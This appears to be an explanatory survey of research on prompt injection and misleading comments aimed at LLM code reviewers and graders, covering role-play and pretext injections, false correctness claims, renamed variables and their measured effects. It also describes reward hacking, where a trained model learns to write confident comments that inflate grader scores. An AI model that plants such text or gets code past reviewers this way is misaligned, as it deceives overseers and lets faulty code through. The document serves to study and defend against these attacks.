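# Prompt injection and persuasive comments aimed at LLM code reviewers

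## What is an LLM code reviewer, and how can text in the code mislead it?

An LLM code reviewer is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, that reads source code and judges it. Its verdict may be an approval or rejection, a mark out of 100, or a list of faults. Software companies use these reviewers to check changes to their products, universities use them to mark programming coursework, and AI developers use them to score code that other models write. A reviewer whose verdict is used as a score is called a grader.

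Programmers leave comments in source code to explain their work to one another. The computer skips these comments when it runs the program, but a language model reviewing the code reads them. An author who wants bad code to pass can therefore add text that doesn't change what the program does but may change the model's verdict. Some of this text contains instructions to the model, which security researchers call prompt injection. Some of it only makes the code sound better than it is.

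### Where models judge code

On a shared software project, a programmer proposes a change as a pull request, which contains the edited lines, a title and a description. Someone reviews the request, and if they approve it, the change merges into the main code. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes how automated review works. Opening a pull request starts a temporary machine, which downloads the project and calls an LLM with a prompt. The project's developers write this prompt, which lists what to check. The LLM can also search other files and the project's history. It then posts comments and recommends accepting or rejecting the change.

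A major reason companies use models to review code is the amount of code to review. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, reported in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* that its code output per engineer had grown 200% in a year and that review had become a bottleneck. It runs its own reviewer on nearly every pull request. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that Copilot accounts for more than one in five code reviews on GitHub, and that over 12,000 organizations run it on every pull request.

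LLM reviewers differ in how much their verdicts can do without a human. Copilot leaves only comments by default, but since September 2026 administrators can let its approval count toward the approvals a project requires, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The web infrastructure company Cloudflare gives its internal system more power. *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) reports that the system completed 131,246 review runs in 30 days, and that any critical finding blocks the merge, while a single warning in an otherwise clean change still gets an approval. Under rules like these, an author can get a faulty change approved even if the reviewer notices the fault, as long as it rates the fault one step less serious.

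Often AI is the only reviewer. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents. Only 38.6% received any review, and of those, 58.8% were reviewed by AI alone. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, call it "closed-loop AI review" when AI alone reviews AI-written code, though they note that their data would not show whether a human also took part. IT Brew's *Why developer review requires a hybrid strategy* describes a study of one mid-size company by researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. As AI-written pull requests increased there, the share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

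LLM code reviewers miss many issues even when nobody is trying to mislead them. GitHub Copilot now sends the same change to several AI reviewers and merges their findings. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) reports GitHub's own estimates that the most thorough tier, with eight reviewers and a median cost of $7.90 per review, caught 67% of issues, while the cheapest, at $0.19, caught 57%.

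The second setting is marking. *Mark My Works Autograder for Programming Courses* (2026) describes a first-year engineering course at UNSW Canberra whose students hand in almost 600 notebooks a semester (documents that mix code, its output and written explanation). Tutors apply the rubric unevenly, and students want feedback before the deadline. Hajizada, Ansari and Di Caro (2026), in *Beyond Unit Tests*, ran an LLM grader in a live machine learning course of 24 students. They treated everything a student wrote as untrusted input, and teaching staff reviewed every score before its release.

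The third setting is training other models. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes answers, and the training procedure adjusts it to make high-scoring answers more likely. A grader can supply the scores. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) describes related uses in automated programming systems, where judge models rank candidate patches, decide when to stop and give feedback for the next attempt. People rarely see individual verdicts here, because each score goes straight into the next step.

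In all three settings, an obvious alternative is the execution test, which runs the code on known inputs and compares the outputs with the right ones. Comments can't affect the result because they aren't executed. But somebody has to write the test, know the right outputs and set up an environment in which the code runs, and many projects have only partial tests. Zhao and colleagues note that developers also use judges to filter candidates before resource-intensive execution. Some work has no fixed right output. In the notebooks that Hajizada and colleagues grade, for example, a student chooses which variable to drop from a model, and the correct interpretation in a later answer depends on that choice. Execution tests can also miss security flaws, since a vulnerable program can pass every test of its intended function.

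Test suites can also be poor. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, checked a benchmark of 230 Java and 230 Python problems before relying on it. The reference solutions to 59 problems failed their own tests. An empty function passed the tests for nine of the Java problems, and a function that returned a dummy value such as zero passed for 17 more. But the models weren't a reliable replacement for tests. GPT-4-turbo, the best of the eight older models in the study, judged half of the wrong implementations to be correct, even with no misleading text added.

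### How a comment reaches the reviewer

The following Python function should return the largest number in a list.

```python
def largest(numbers):
    best = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

The function has a bug. The search starts from zero, so if every number in the list is negative, none exceeds the starting value. For the list −5, −2, the function returns 0 instead of −2. Here is the same function with a false comment.

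```python
def largest(numbers):
    # Works for every non-empty list, including all-negative ones.
    best = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

The Python interpreter, which runs the code, discards the comment before executing anything. Both versions return 0 for the input −5, −2, and both fail an execution test with that input.

The software around a language model joins the operator's instructions and the material for review into one text, splits it into tokens (words and fragments of words), and passes them to the model as a single sequence, with comments and code together. Programmers can put delimiters around the untrusted part, but the model still has to rely on its training to distinguish code, which determines what the program does, from comments, which don't affect it. *ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) describes these as two channels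 in source code. The formal channel determines execution. The natural-language channel, made up of comments, names and documentation, has no effect on the compiled program, but both people and models read it.

A reviewer cannot simply ignore the second channel, because much of the information in it is true and useful. Suppose the comment on the function above had claimed that the rest of the program only ever passes in positive numbers. The function is correct if that claim is true and has a real bug if it is false, but nothing inside the function shows which. A careful reader can tell that the first comment is false by tracing the loop, but checking this one would require searching every place that calls the function. Wu and Nita-Rotaru point out that verifying every such claim would take far more effort than an ordinary review allows.

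### Orders, claims and their authors

An embedded instruction is a command to the reviewer inside the material under review. *Important You should give me full credits!* (2026) tests five hand-written types on graders of student answers: a direct demand for full marks, a claim that the rubric has changed, a declaration that any answer is correct, a trivial replacement for the question, and a new role for the grader as a lenient teacher.

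A persuasive comment makes a false or irrelevant claim in the code's favour and leaves the reviewer to draw the conclusion, without giving an order. The false comment on `largest` is an example. In *How to Trick Your AI TA*, Sahoo, Majhi and colleagues (2025) list several persuasive types separately from orders, including invented evidence (a statement that all tests passed), appeals to how teaching assistants normally mark, and compliments to the grader. Wu and Nita-Rotaru add fabricated output from analysis tools that nobody ran.

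Instructions and factual claims can be hard to tell apart. An announcement that the rubric has changed is phrased as a factual claim, but it belongs with the instructions because it works by changing the reviewer's task. A claim that the tests passed corrupts the evidence without changing the task. The distinction matters for defence because an operator can set a general rule that nothing in a submission has authority over the reviewer, and a model that follows the rule can dismiss an embedded instruction without examining the code. A claim about the code may be true, so no such rule is enough to dismiss it.

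People who write such text have different aims and face different risks. A hostile contributor wants to get a vulnerability or a malicious program past the reviewer. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the company's threat researchers found a script on its platform with thousands of lines of repetitive notices, in several languages, addressed to AI auditors. They found it during a surge of scripts for tunnelling VPN and proxy traffic through Cloudflare's servers. The contributor may also be a coding agent that an attacker has taken over or manipulated, which is the case Wu and Nita-Rotaru study.

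A student or programming contestant wants a better mark for work that may be merely incomplete. Any text meant to mislead the reviewer stays in the file under the author's name, so anyone who opens the submission later can find it.

Training can produce misleading comments even if no person writes or plans them and the model has no intent to mislead. If answers with confident comments happen to score higher with the grader, training makes such comments more frequent, whether or not the code improves. This would be a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well under the training reward without doing the task as intended.

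People have worried since at least 2023 that models could write such text themselves. *Exploring the Robustness of Model-Graded Evaluations and Automated Interpretability* (Lermen and Kvapil, 2023) added text addressed to the grader in evaluations where one model grades another's answers. In one test, the grader rated funniness from 1 to 5 on ten prompts about fruit. Asking for a high score raised GPT-3.5-turbo's average rating from 2.9 to 4.1 but had little effect on GPT-4 (2.1 without the request, 2.0 with it). GPT-4 gave all ten a 5 when the added text imitated a finished grade followed by a new, trivial question. Results were mixed in another test, where the grader rated 24 plans for deceptiveness, and one injection meant to lower GPT-4's average deception score raised it slightly. The project began at a hackathon and used very small samples, so the results show only that it was possible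 to manipulate the grader this way.

Lermen and Kvapil wrote all of these injections themselves. They said they were concerned about future systems that might add similar text "out of their own volition". A model that writes programs for a grader is in the same position as the model they described, although they did not study code.

### Measuring the effect

A false approval is a verdict that accepts wrong, vulnerable or malicious code. To isolate the effect of added text on false approvals, a paired comparison gives the reviewer the same code with and without the text and changes nothing else. Counting false approvals only on manipulated code doesn't isolate this effect, because a reviewer may approve wrong code anyway, as GPT-4-turbo did for half of the wrong programs in the study by Crupi and colleagues. Similarly, Sahoo and colleagues count a manipulation as successful when the grade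 exceeds the correct one by more than 15%, so a grader that is already generous raises the reported success rate.

Take 100 defective changes. A reviewer approves 10 of them as they stand and 18 once each carries a reassuring comment. False approvals have risen by 8 percentage points. Behind that difference lie the individual verdicts:

| | Approved with comment | Rejected with comment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
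| Approved without comment | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Rejected without comment | 11 | 79 | 90 |
| Total | 18 | 82 | 100 |

Eleven verdicts changed to approval and three to rejection. Some changes are normal, because models often give different answers to identical input. When Hajizada and colleagues had models grade the same 23 notebooks five times, GPT-4.1 gave 65.2% of the students the same total each time, and GPT-5 did so for only 13.0%. The 8-point rise could therefore, in principle, be random variation.

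McNemar's test checks this using only the 14 flips, because the 86 unchanged verdicts don't show a direction. If the comment made no difference, each flip would be equally likely to go either way. The chance of 11 or more going in the observed direction would then be (364 + 91 + 14 + 1) / 16,384, or about 0.029. Doubling this to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives a p-value of about 0.057, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The result is suggestive, and a careful experimenter would collect more data. With 200 changes and the same proportions (22 flips against 6), the p-value would be about 0.004.

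The same 8-point change would be stronger evidence if eight verdicts had flipped to approval and none the other way, giving a p-value of about 0.008. Alexopoulos and colleagues use the two-proportion z-test, which treats the two sets of verdicts as separate samples. In this example, it gives a p-value of roughly 0.10 for any combination of flips that produces the same 8-point change. The choice of test hardly matters for the largest effects they report, but it can change the conclusion for an effect of a few points.

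An experimenter testing a reviewer has to count false rejections, where it turns down good code, as well as false approvals, because a reviewer that rejected everything would have no false approvals and would be useless. Alexopoulos and colleagues gave six models 247 vulnerable files and 250 files in which developers had fixed the vulnerability. With a neutral prompt, GPT-4o-mini flagged 97.2% of the vulnerable files but cleared only 3.2% of the fixed ones. When the prompt asserted that the code did not contain the vulnerability, the model flagged 3.6% of the vulnerable files and cleared 98.0% of the fixed ones. It could barely tell the files apart under either prompt, and the assertion switched it from flagging nearly everything to clearing nearly everything. Testing only the vulnerable files would have suggested that the assertion had ruined a good detector.

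Even these counts need careful interpretation. A fixed file can contain another genuine defect, so flagging it isn't always a mistake. A correct rejection can also rest on a wrong reason. Alexopoulos and colleagues compared the models' explanations with the actual fixes and found that, under the neutral prompt, between 46% and 71% of the correct flags had an incorrect justification, depending on the model. If a comment then turns such a flag into an approval, the approval is false, but the comment didn't hide the real flaw because the model had never found it.

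## Do false claims of correctness make graders accept wrong code?

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, put a two-word comment declaring the code correct at the top of wrong programs and asked six language models to grade them. The comment raised the share of wrong programs that each model accepted by 8 to 25 percentage points, averaged over five programming languages. A software vendor tried longer and more persuasive claims on patches for real projects, and its grader's scores barely changed.

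### Contest programs with one thing changed

Moon and colleagues took their programs from CodeNet, a collection of programming contest submissions. They used beginner-level problems from the contest site AtCoder, 200 for each of C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. For each problem, they randomly picked one correct and one incorrect solution, which gave 2,000 programs. The incorrect ones ran but produced wrong answers. The researchers deleted all the contestants' comments, so the only comments in the files were those the researchers added.

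Each grader saw the task description and the code, explained its reasoning, and answered "correct" or "incorrect". It had no tests or reference solution and could not run code. The six graders were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two sizes of Llama 3.1, all released in 2024 or early 2025.

Moon and colleagues tried six changes, one at a time. None of them alters what the program does or gives the grader an order. The table shows the effect of each on GPT-4o, in percentage points, averaged over the five languages.

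| Change | What the researchers did | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declared correctness | Added a two-word comment calling the code correct | +11.0 | +6.3 |
| Authority | Added a comment crediting an expert and vouching for the result | +2.1 | +1.3 |
| Reverse authority | Added a comment crediting a beginner and warning of mistakes | −6.3 | −5.2 |
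| Misleading task | Added two or three comments misdescribing what the code does | −17.2 | −24.5 |
| Variable renaming | Replaced each variable name with 24 random letters | +4.5 | −0.3 |
| Illusory complexity | Inserted a function that the program never uses | −1.0 | −4.3 |

The effects mostly went in the same direction for the other models. Self-declared correctness always made graders more lenient. Misleading-task comments made them stricter in every comparison but one, and reverse authority did so in 95% of comparisons. Renaming made them more lenient in 80%. Adding a single unused function had no consistent effect in either direction.

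### The bare claim that the code is correct

The next table shows what the two-word comment did to each model, again averaged over the five languages.

| Grader | Wrong programs accepted, no comment | With comment | Correct programs accepted, no comment | With comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.5% | 51.5% | 86.5% | 92.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.5% | 18.5% | 43.8% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.8% | 44.7% | 79.7% | 88.0% |
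| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.6% | 37.4% | 66.0% | 82.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20.8% | 43.3% | 52.6% | 79.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.9% | 34.4% | 20.9% | 54.1% |

These differences are too large to be random variation. The comment raised false approvals in all 30 combinations of model and language. Each average covers 1,000 wrong programs, and even ignoring the pairing, GPT-4o's 11-point rise is about five standard errors (a standard error is the typical size of chance variation in such a difference).

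The comment also made the graders accept more of the correct programs. They became more lenient overall, but not much worse at telling correct code from wrong code. GPT-4o's overall accuracy fell from 73.0% to 70.6%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's changed by less than half a point. The smaller Llama model became about four points more accurate, because it had been rejecting nearly four in five correct programs and the comment made it less strict. Measuring only overall accuracy would therefore miss the increase in false approvals, which are all that matter to someone submitting wrong code. For the smaller Llama model, the comment more than tripled false approvals.

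### Claims about the author

An appeal to expertise had far less effect. Moon and colleagues wrote ten authority comments and chose one at random for each program. Every comment said that a skilled programmer had written the code and also vouched that it was correct. Yet the average change in false approvals ranged from a 1.1-point fall for the larger Llama model to a 2.1-point rise for GPT-4o. With 1,000 wrong programs, even the GPT-4o rise could easily be due to chance.

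It isn't clear why a sentence guaranteeing correct results has so much less effect than a two-word comment. A grader may treat the short comment as a label from whoever prepared the material, since it contains the word the grader has to choose for its verdict, but the study did not test this. Moon and colleagues used only one fixed phrase for self-declared correctness, so the large effect may not hold for other claims of correctness.

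Comments attributing the code to a beginner had more influence than those attributing it to an expert. The beginner comments lowered acceptance of correct programs by 12.4 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 14.3 points for GPT-4o-mini, but by only 1.5 points for the larger Llama model. They also warned that the code might be wrong, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the claimed inexperience from that of the warning.

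### The 26.7-point drop

The most prominent result reported by Moon and colleagues, a drop of up to 26.7 percentage points in GPT-4o's accuracy, measures false rejections of correct code. GPT-4o accepted 86.5% of the correct Java programs when they were unmodified and 59.8% when they carried misleading-task comments. The same kind of comment reduced its approvals of wrong Java programs from 36.7% to 21.5%.

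This is because the researchers asked another model, OpenAI's o4-mini, to write comments that misdescribed what each program did while borrowing a term or two from the task description. A grader that relies on such a comment treats the program as a solution to some other problem and rejects it.

In one of the study's examples, a program must calculate how long a group needs to travel through six cities when each of the five connections between them can carry a limited number of people per minute. The correct program finds the connection with the smallest capacity, because everyone has to queue for it. The grader followed this logic and accepted the program. When the same program came with a false description, the grader used the description in its reasoning and rejected it.

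So graders sometimes believe a comment over the code beside it. An author could use this to sabotage someone else's correct code, but these comments would not help wrong code pass. A cheat would benefit more from a specific false comment saying that the code does exactly what the task asks, like the one on the `largest` function in the previous section, but that isn't one of the six changes.

Lam, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CodeCrash*, found a related weakness outside grading. They tested 17 models on 1,279 questions about code, after changing the code's structure and adding misleading text. On questions that asked what a program would output, performance fell by 23.2% on average, and by 13.8% when the models reasoned step by step. A grader has to do the same kind of tracing to check a comment, so these results suggest that misleading text can interfere with the check itself. However,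 the averages also include the effect of structural changes, so they don't measure the effect of comments alone.

### Renamed variables and unused code

Renaming adds no claim to the code, but it raised false approvals by more than the expert comments did. The average rise was 10.0 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 7.2 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 4.5 for GPT-4o. The expert comments changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate by only 0.2 points. Deleting the comments from a submission would not remove the effect of renaming.

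Moon and colleagues varied the length of the random names in the Python programs graded by Gemini 2.0 Flash. One-letter names made the grader stricter, but names of two letters or more made it more lenient, and the effect grew with length. They suggest that the model may treat long names as a sign of sophistication.

Another explanation is that meaningless names make bugs harder to find. A reader can infer from the name `total` what the variable should contain, so a line that puts something else in it stands out. The study's worked examples give this some support, because the grader reasoned incorrectly about the code after renaming. When the code instead came with a claim of correctness or expertise, the grader reasoned soundly but gave a verdict that contradicted its reasoning. But lost meaning can't explain why longer random names had more effect than shorter ones, since both are equally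 meaningless. A few examples also aren't enough to decide between the two explanations.

Extra code had a clear effect only when there was a lot of it. With eight unused functions added to each Python program, Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted about 53% of the wrong programs, up from 36.5%, and 89.3% of the correct ones, up from 79.7%. These additions made the programs more than five times their original length, and Moon and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of apparent complexity from that of length.

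### Bigger models, code models and written test cases

Moon and colleagues conclude that larger models aren't reliably more robust. They found that misleading-task comments caused bigger changes in GPT-4o than in GPT-4o-mini, and in the 70-billion-parameter Llama than in the 8-billion one. The difference between the Llama models is partly because the smaller one accepted only 12% of the correct Python programs without the comments, so no comment could have lowered that figure by more than 12 points. The claim of correctness pushed verdicts toward acceptance, which both Llama models had room to increase. The smaller one shifted slightly more, by 28.7 points on average against 24.7 (counting changes on correct and wrong programs together).

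Training on code didn't protect graders either. Code Llama 34B, an older model specialized for programming, was already nearly useless as a grader, accepting 79% of the wrong Python programs when no comment was added. With the two-word claim, it accepted 98% of them and every correct program.

The researchers also tried a different procedure with Gemini 2.0 Flash on the Python programs. The model first wrote test cases from the task description, then reasoned through what the code would return on those cases, without running it, before giving a verdict. With this procedure, the claim of correctness raised false approvals by 6.7 points instead of 11.7. But on programs with no added text, the grader's accuracy fell from 71.6% to 66.8%, mainly because it accepted only 63.8% of the correct programs, down from 79.7%.

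### Choosing between two solutions

A grader can also compare two solutions and pick the better one. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,352 pairs built from recent contest problems, each with one right and one wrong answer, so guessing scores 50%. The pairs cover three tasks: writing code, repairing it, and writing a unit test (here, an input with its expected output). Strong models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced the answers, and the wrong ones often contain subtle mistakes.

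Among the 26 graders, reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, did much better than the others. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 82.1% over the three tasks and Claude 4 Sonnet 79.9%, compared with 59.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 54.8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Size mattered less. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, scored 65.6%, while Self-Taught-70B, a much larger model trained as a grader, scored 56.4%.

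Two of the four commercial graders in the study by Moon and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored not far above chance on these harder pairs. This helps in interpreting the study's results, because a grader that can't find the bug has little besides the comment to go on.

The better graders are still affected, though. In the conference version of the benchmark, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) also added misleading comments and changed variable names. They found that all models, including reasoning models, were sensitive to these changes and to the order of the two answers. In the 2025 experiments, swapping the order alone had changed accuracy by up to 14 points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least affected. If a grader picks a different winner when the answers swap places, its judgment of which one is correct is unstable, and a comment could plausibly change its choice.

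Scoring answers one at a time doesn't avoid the problem. When Jiang and colleagues had ten reasoning models mark each answer from 1 to 5, the right and wrong answers received equal marks in 37% to 60% of pairs. A comment that raised the wrong answer's mark by one would put it ahead in any of these ties.

In the 2025 experiments, Jiang and colleagues also measured how much graders gain from ordinary comments, which the coding models had written without meaning to mislead. When they removed these comments from the code-writing pairs and retested 12 graders, average accuracy fell from 70.3% to 69.3%. They call the decline significant, but it is small, and not every grader did worse. One 14-billion-parameter grader lost 3.1 points, while Claude 4 Sonnet gained 1.3. Honest comments therefore helped graders only a little on self-contained contest problems, though they may matter more in a large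 project.

### Cues placed outside the code

Zhao and colleagues also had graders choose between two solutions, but they put their cues in notes within the grader's prompt. In the authority test, a note said that the first solution followed an expert handbook and that the second took an unorthodox approach. Other notes said that most developers preferred one solution, that it was a refined version of the other, or that its author wrote in a confident tone. They tested twelve types of cue in all, without changing the code.

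The graders were two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, and one of OpenAI's GPT models. Authority notes caused large shifts in both Qwen models on all three tasks, as did notes about refinement, tone, length and visible reasoning. Accuracy often rose when the note favoured the right solution and fell steeply when it favoured the wrong one. The GPT model was more accurate without notes, but they still affected it. Its largest change was on unit tests, where a note about irrelevant features such as rich formatting lowered its accuracy from 77.5% to 62.5%.

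Authority was among the strongest cues in this study, but Moon and colleagues found it among the weakest. The two studies used different models and different forms of verdict, but the position of the text may matter too. A note in the prompt appears to come from the operator, who has no obvious reason to lie about the code, while a comment comes from the code's author. This study's results are therefore stronger evidence about systems that pass labels to the grader, such as the name of the model that wrote each answer, than about comments. One of the Qwen configurations was also unreliable, giving a verdict in the required format on only about 44% of inputs.

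### A vendor's null result

The main evidence that persuasive comments don't work comes from Faros AI, which tested its own LLM grader. The company sells software that measures the work of engineering teams, and it uses the grader to compare coding models for its customers. One model explores a project and writes a weighted checklist of what a correct patch must do. A second model then scores each patch against the checklist from 0 to 1, without running the code.

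Faros AI's *The effort halo* reports three paired comparisons on patches that had failed their tests:

- Adding neutral comments, and comments that repeated the task's wording, changed the average score by about −0.009.
- Adding professional, persuasive comments that claimed the patch was correct and complete changed it by about +0.003.
- Removing the comments that the coding model had written changed it by about −0.006.

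None of these was statistically distinguishable from zero. Faros AI then added more to each of 149 failed Python patches: about nine logging lines, four error-handling wrappers and five professional comments. The average score fell by 0.05, mostly because the checklists penalized patches that went beyond the task. Similar additions lowered scores by 0.07 in JavaScript and TypeScript and by 0.03 in Go. No failed patch reached the score the company associates with a solved task.

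Faros AI began these experiments because models whose failed patches scored higher than they deserved also tended to write more comments, with a correlation of +0.50. The paired comparisons showed that the comments weren't the cause. By elimination, the company attributes the excess to the overall style of the code, which no single added feature reproduces. The grader didn't respond to praise, but it did respond to something other than whether the code worked. When two coding tools ran the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its failed patches averaged 0.68 with one tool and 0.47 with the other.

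There are reasons to give this result limited weight. Faros AI has a commercial interest in showing that its grader is hard to game, although the same article also reports a flaw in the grader. The article does not name the grader models, and for the comment experiments it omits the number of patches and the uncertainty around the averages. An average change near zero could also result from rises and falls that cancel out. The scores also had limited room to rise. On one benchmark, failed patches from seven models averaged between 0.68 and 0.87 before any additions.

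Still, the test is closer to ordinary software work than contest problems are, and its persuasive comments contained more argument than a two-word claim. The two experiments differ in the code, the wording of the claim, the form of the verdict and probably the grader. Their results don't contradict each other, but they don't show which of these differences matters.

### The age of the graders

The newest graders named in these experiments are the Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4 models, from 2025. Moon and colleagues tested an earlier generation, and Zhao and colleagues used two small Qwen models from 2024 and 2025. More recent models, such as Claude Opus 4.7, wrote some of the patches in Faros AI's article, but the article doesn't identify the models that graded them.

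None of these results comes from a grader identified as a 2026 frontier model. GPT-4o's 51.5% false approval rate shouldn't be taken as an estimate for current systems, which are far better at finding bugs. These results don't show whether current systems also give less weight to a false claim when they miss a bug. Testing this by repeating the two-word comparison on all of the original programs would take only 4,000 short verdicts per model.

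## Do graders obey instructions hidden in a submission?

Many graders do, although the rate varies widely with the model and the type of instruction. In the most detailed test on programming coursework, text that cast the grader as a generous teacher raised marks by more than 15 points out of 100 on 97% of submissions with one model and on 30% with another. Plain demands for full marks often have less effect. When researchers at the Wharton School put such demands in essays and research papers, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 gave almost the same scores as without them.

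The first experiments used general-purpose LLM judges. Maloyan and Namiot (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on four tasks and reported attack success rates of up to 73.8%. Attacks succeeded more often against smaller models, averaging 65.9% for Gemma 3 4B. *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks* (2025), from the same group, supplied one of the types of instruction that other researchers later adapted for coursework. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus are now several generations old, so these rates are mainly of historical interest.

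### Poisoned coursework

In *How to Trick Your AI TA* (December 2025), Sahoo and colleagues applied the idea to student programs. They added text to programs from real courses, mostly in comments and docstrings (blocks of text that describe a function), to make a dataset of 25,000 altered submissions. They withdrew the paper in February 2026, explaining that their own more rigorous study had superseded its methods and results. Its figures are therefore provisional, but they show how much the choice of measure matters.

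Across 17 types of text and six graders, the success rate averaged 30.5%, but score inflation averaged only about 3 points. The success rate counts marks more than 15% too high, whereas score inflation is an average, so marks that are too low offset those that are too high.

Eight of the 17 types had negative average inflation, yet their success rates ranged from 12% to 24%. This can happen because a grader that sometimes marks too high and sometimes too low will overmark some programs whatever the comments contain. A success rate of 20% in this study may therefore reflect no obedience.

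Some effects were far too large for that explanation. The table gives success rates for three types whose published examples contain almost the same demand for full marks. The first type contains little else besides the demand. The second presents it as part of a research study on grading, and the third gives the grader the role of a generous teacher.

| Grader | Bare demand | Research pretext | Generous-teacher role |
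|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4.1% | 96.7% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.0% | 81.1% | 91.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 29.5% | 34.2% | 96.7% |
| Llama 3.1 | 31.1% | 38.5% | 94.3% |
| Llama 3.2 | 51.6% | 13.1% | 91.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 24.6% | 21.2% | 58.2% |

GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash seldom overmarked programs that contained only the bare demand, but they nearly always did when the demand came with a pretext or a role. They would have appeared the safest of the six graders in a test that used only the bare demand. The research pretext made little difference to the Gemma model and seems to have backfired with Llama 3.2, so a type of hidden instruction that works on one grader may fail on another.

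Almost all the reported rates are multiples of 1/122, which suggests that each comes from 122 submissions rather than the full dataset. That sample is large enough to distinguish 4% from 97%, but differences of a few points between graders mean little.

### The compliance paradox

The replacement study, *The Compliance Paradox* (Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues, 2026), comes largely from the same researchers, so it isn't independent confirmation. But it fixes the first study's main weakness by comparing the same program's marks with and without the instruction. An instruction counts as successful only if adding it raises the mark by more than 15 points out of 100.

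The researchers tested nine models on student programs in C, C++, Java and Python, which averaged 45 to 50 lines. They used 650 programs for the larger models and 2,500 for the lighter ones. They placed the text in comments and docstrings, in variable and function names, or in a string inside a branch that never runs, depending on its type. None of these changes affects what the program does. The grader could not run the code. It gave up to 60 marks for correctness, 30 for efficient use of time and memory, and 10 for format.

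The generous-teacher role and its variants again had some of the largest effects. For each model, the table shows this role-play text's success rate, averaged over the four languages, and the average success rate of all the types tested on it. The last column is a severity index for role-play.

| Grader | Role-play text | All types | Severity of role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.1% | 39.4% | 48.4 |
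| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 95.8% | 36.4% | 51.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92.2% | 43.5% | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.0% | 24.1% | 30.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.6% | 60.0% | 42.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.7% | 38.8% | 31.7 |
| GPT-5 | 71.6% | not separate | 28.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.4% | 24.4% | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 29.5% | 25.4% | 0.6 |

The paper's average for GPT-5 over all types equals its role-play rate, probably because the researchers tested that model only on role-play. Among the other types, text meant to dictate the format of the grader's answer was nearly as severe as role-play. Arguments, flattery and appeals to fairness had less effect.

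### How often broken code passed

The paper's headline failure rate of over 95% is the share of submissions whose marks rose by more than 15 points, so it includes a partly working program that went from 65 to 85. Sahoo and colleagues also write that DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 3.1 frequently gave 100 out of 100 to code that does not compile, but they give no count.

The severity index gives a rough lower limit on how many failing programs received a passing mark. For each submission, the index takes the points gained, triples them if the mark rose from below the pass mark of 50 to 50 or above, and caps the result at 100. A submission that doesn't cross the pass mark can gain at most 50 points, so it contributes at most 50 to the average.

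DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 61.1 on C++ programs. If a share *p* of them crossed the pass mark, the average could be no higher than 100*p* + 50(1 − *p*), so the role-play text turned at least 22% of them from fails into passes. The same calculation gives at least 16% for Gemini 2.5 Flash on C++ and 11% for Llama 3.1 8B on Python. The true shares could be much higher. A fail here means that the grader failed the program when it marked it without the text, which isn't quite the same as failing an execution test.

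The index also gives reason to doubt the success rates at the bottom of the table. If 29.5% of GPT-5 mini's marks rose by more than 15 points, those rises alone would add at least 4.4 to its average severity. The reported average is 0.6, so other marks must have fallen by nearly as much in total. That looks more like unstable marking than obedience. GPT-5 mini's rate was also about the same for role-play as for the average type.

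One possible cause is temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Sahoo and colleagues report setting it to zero for every model, but Hajizada and colleagues found that the GPT-5 models they used to mark notebooks required a temperature of at least 1. If the same limit applied here, GPT-5 mini's marks would have varied from run to run even without any added text. The real effect of role-play on GPT-5 mini and GPT-OSS-120B may have been close to zero.

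### Is obedience the cause?

The paper's explanation is that training a model to follow instructions makes it a worse judge, because it also follows instructions in the submission. On this view, GPT-5 mini did well because it was less able to follow the added text, while the full GPT-5 was able to follow it and did so.

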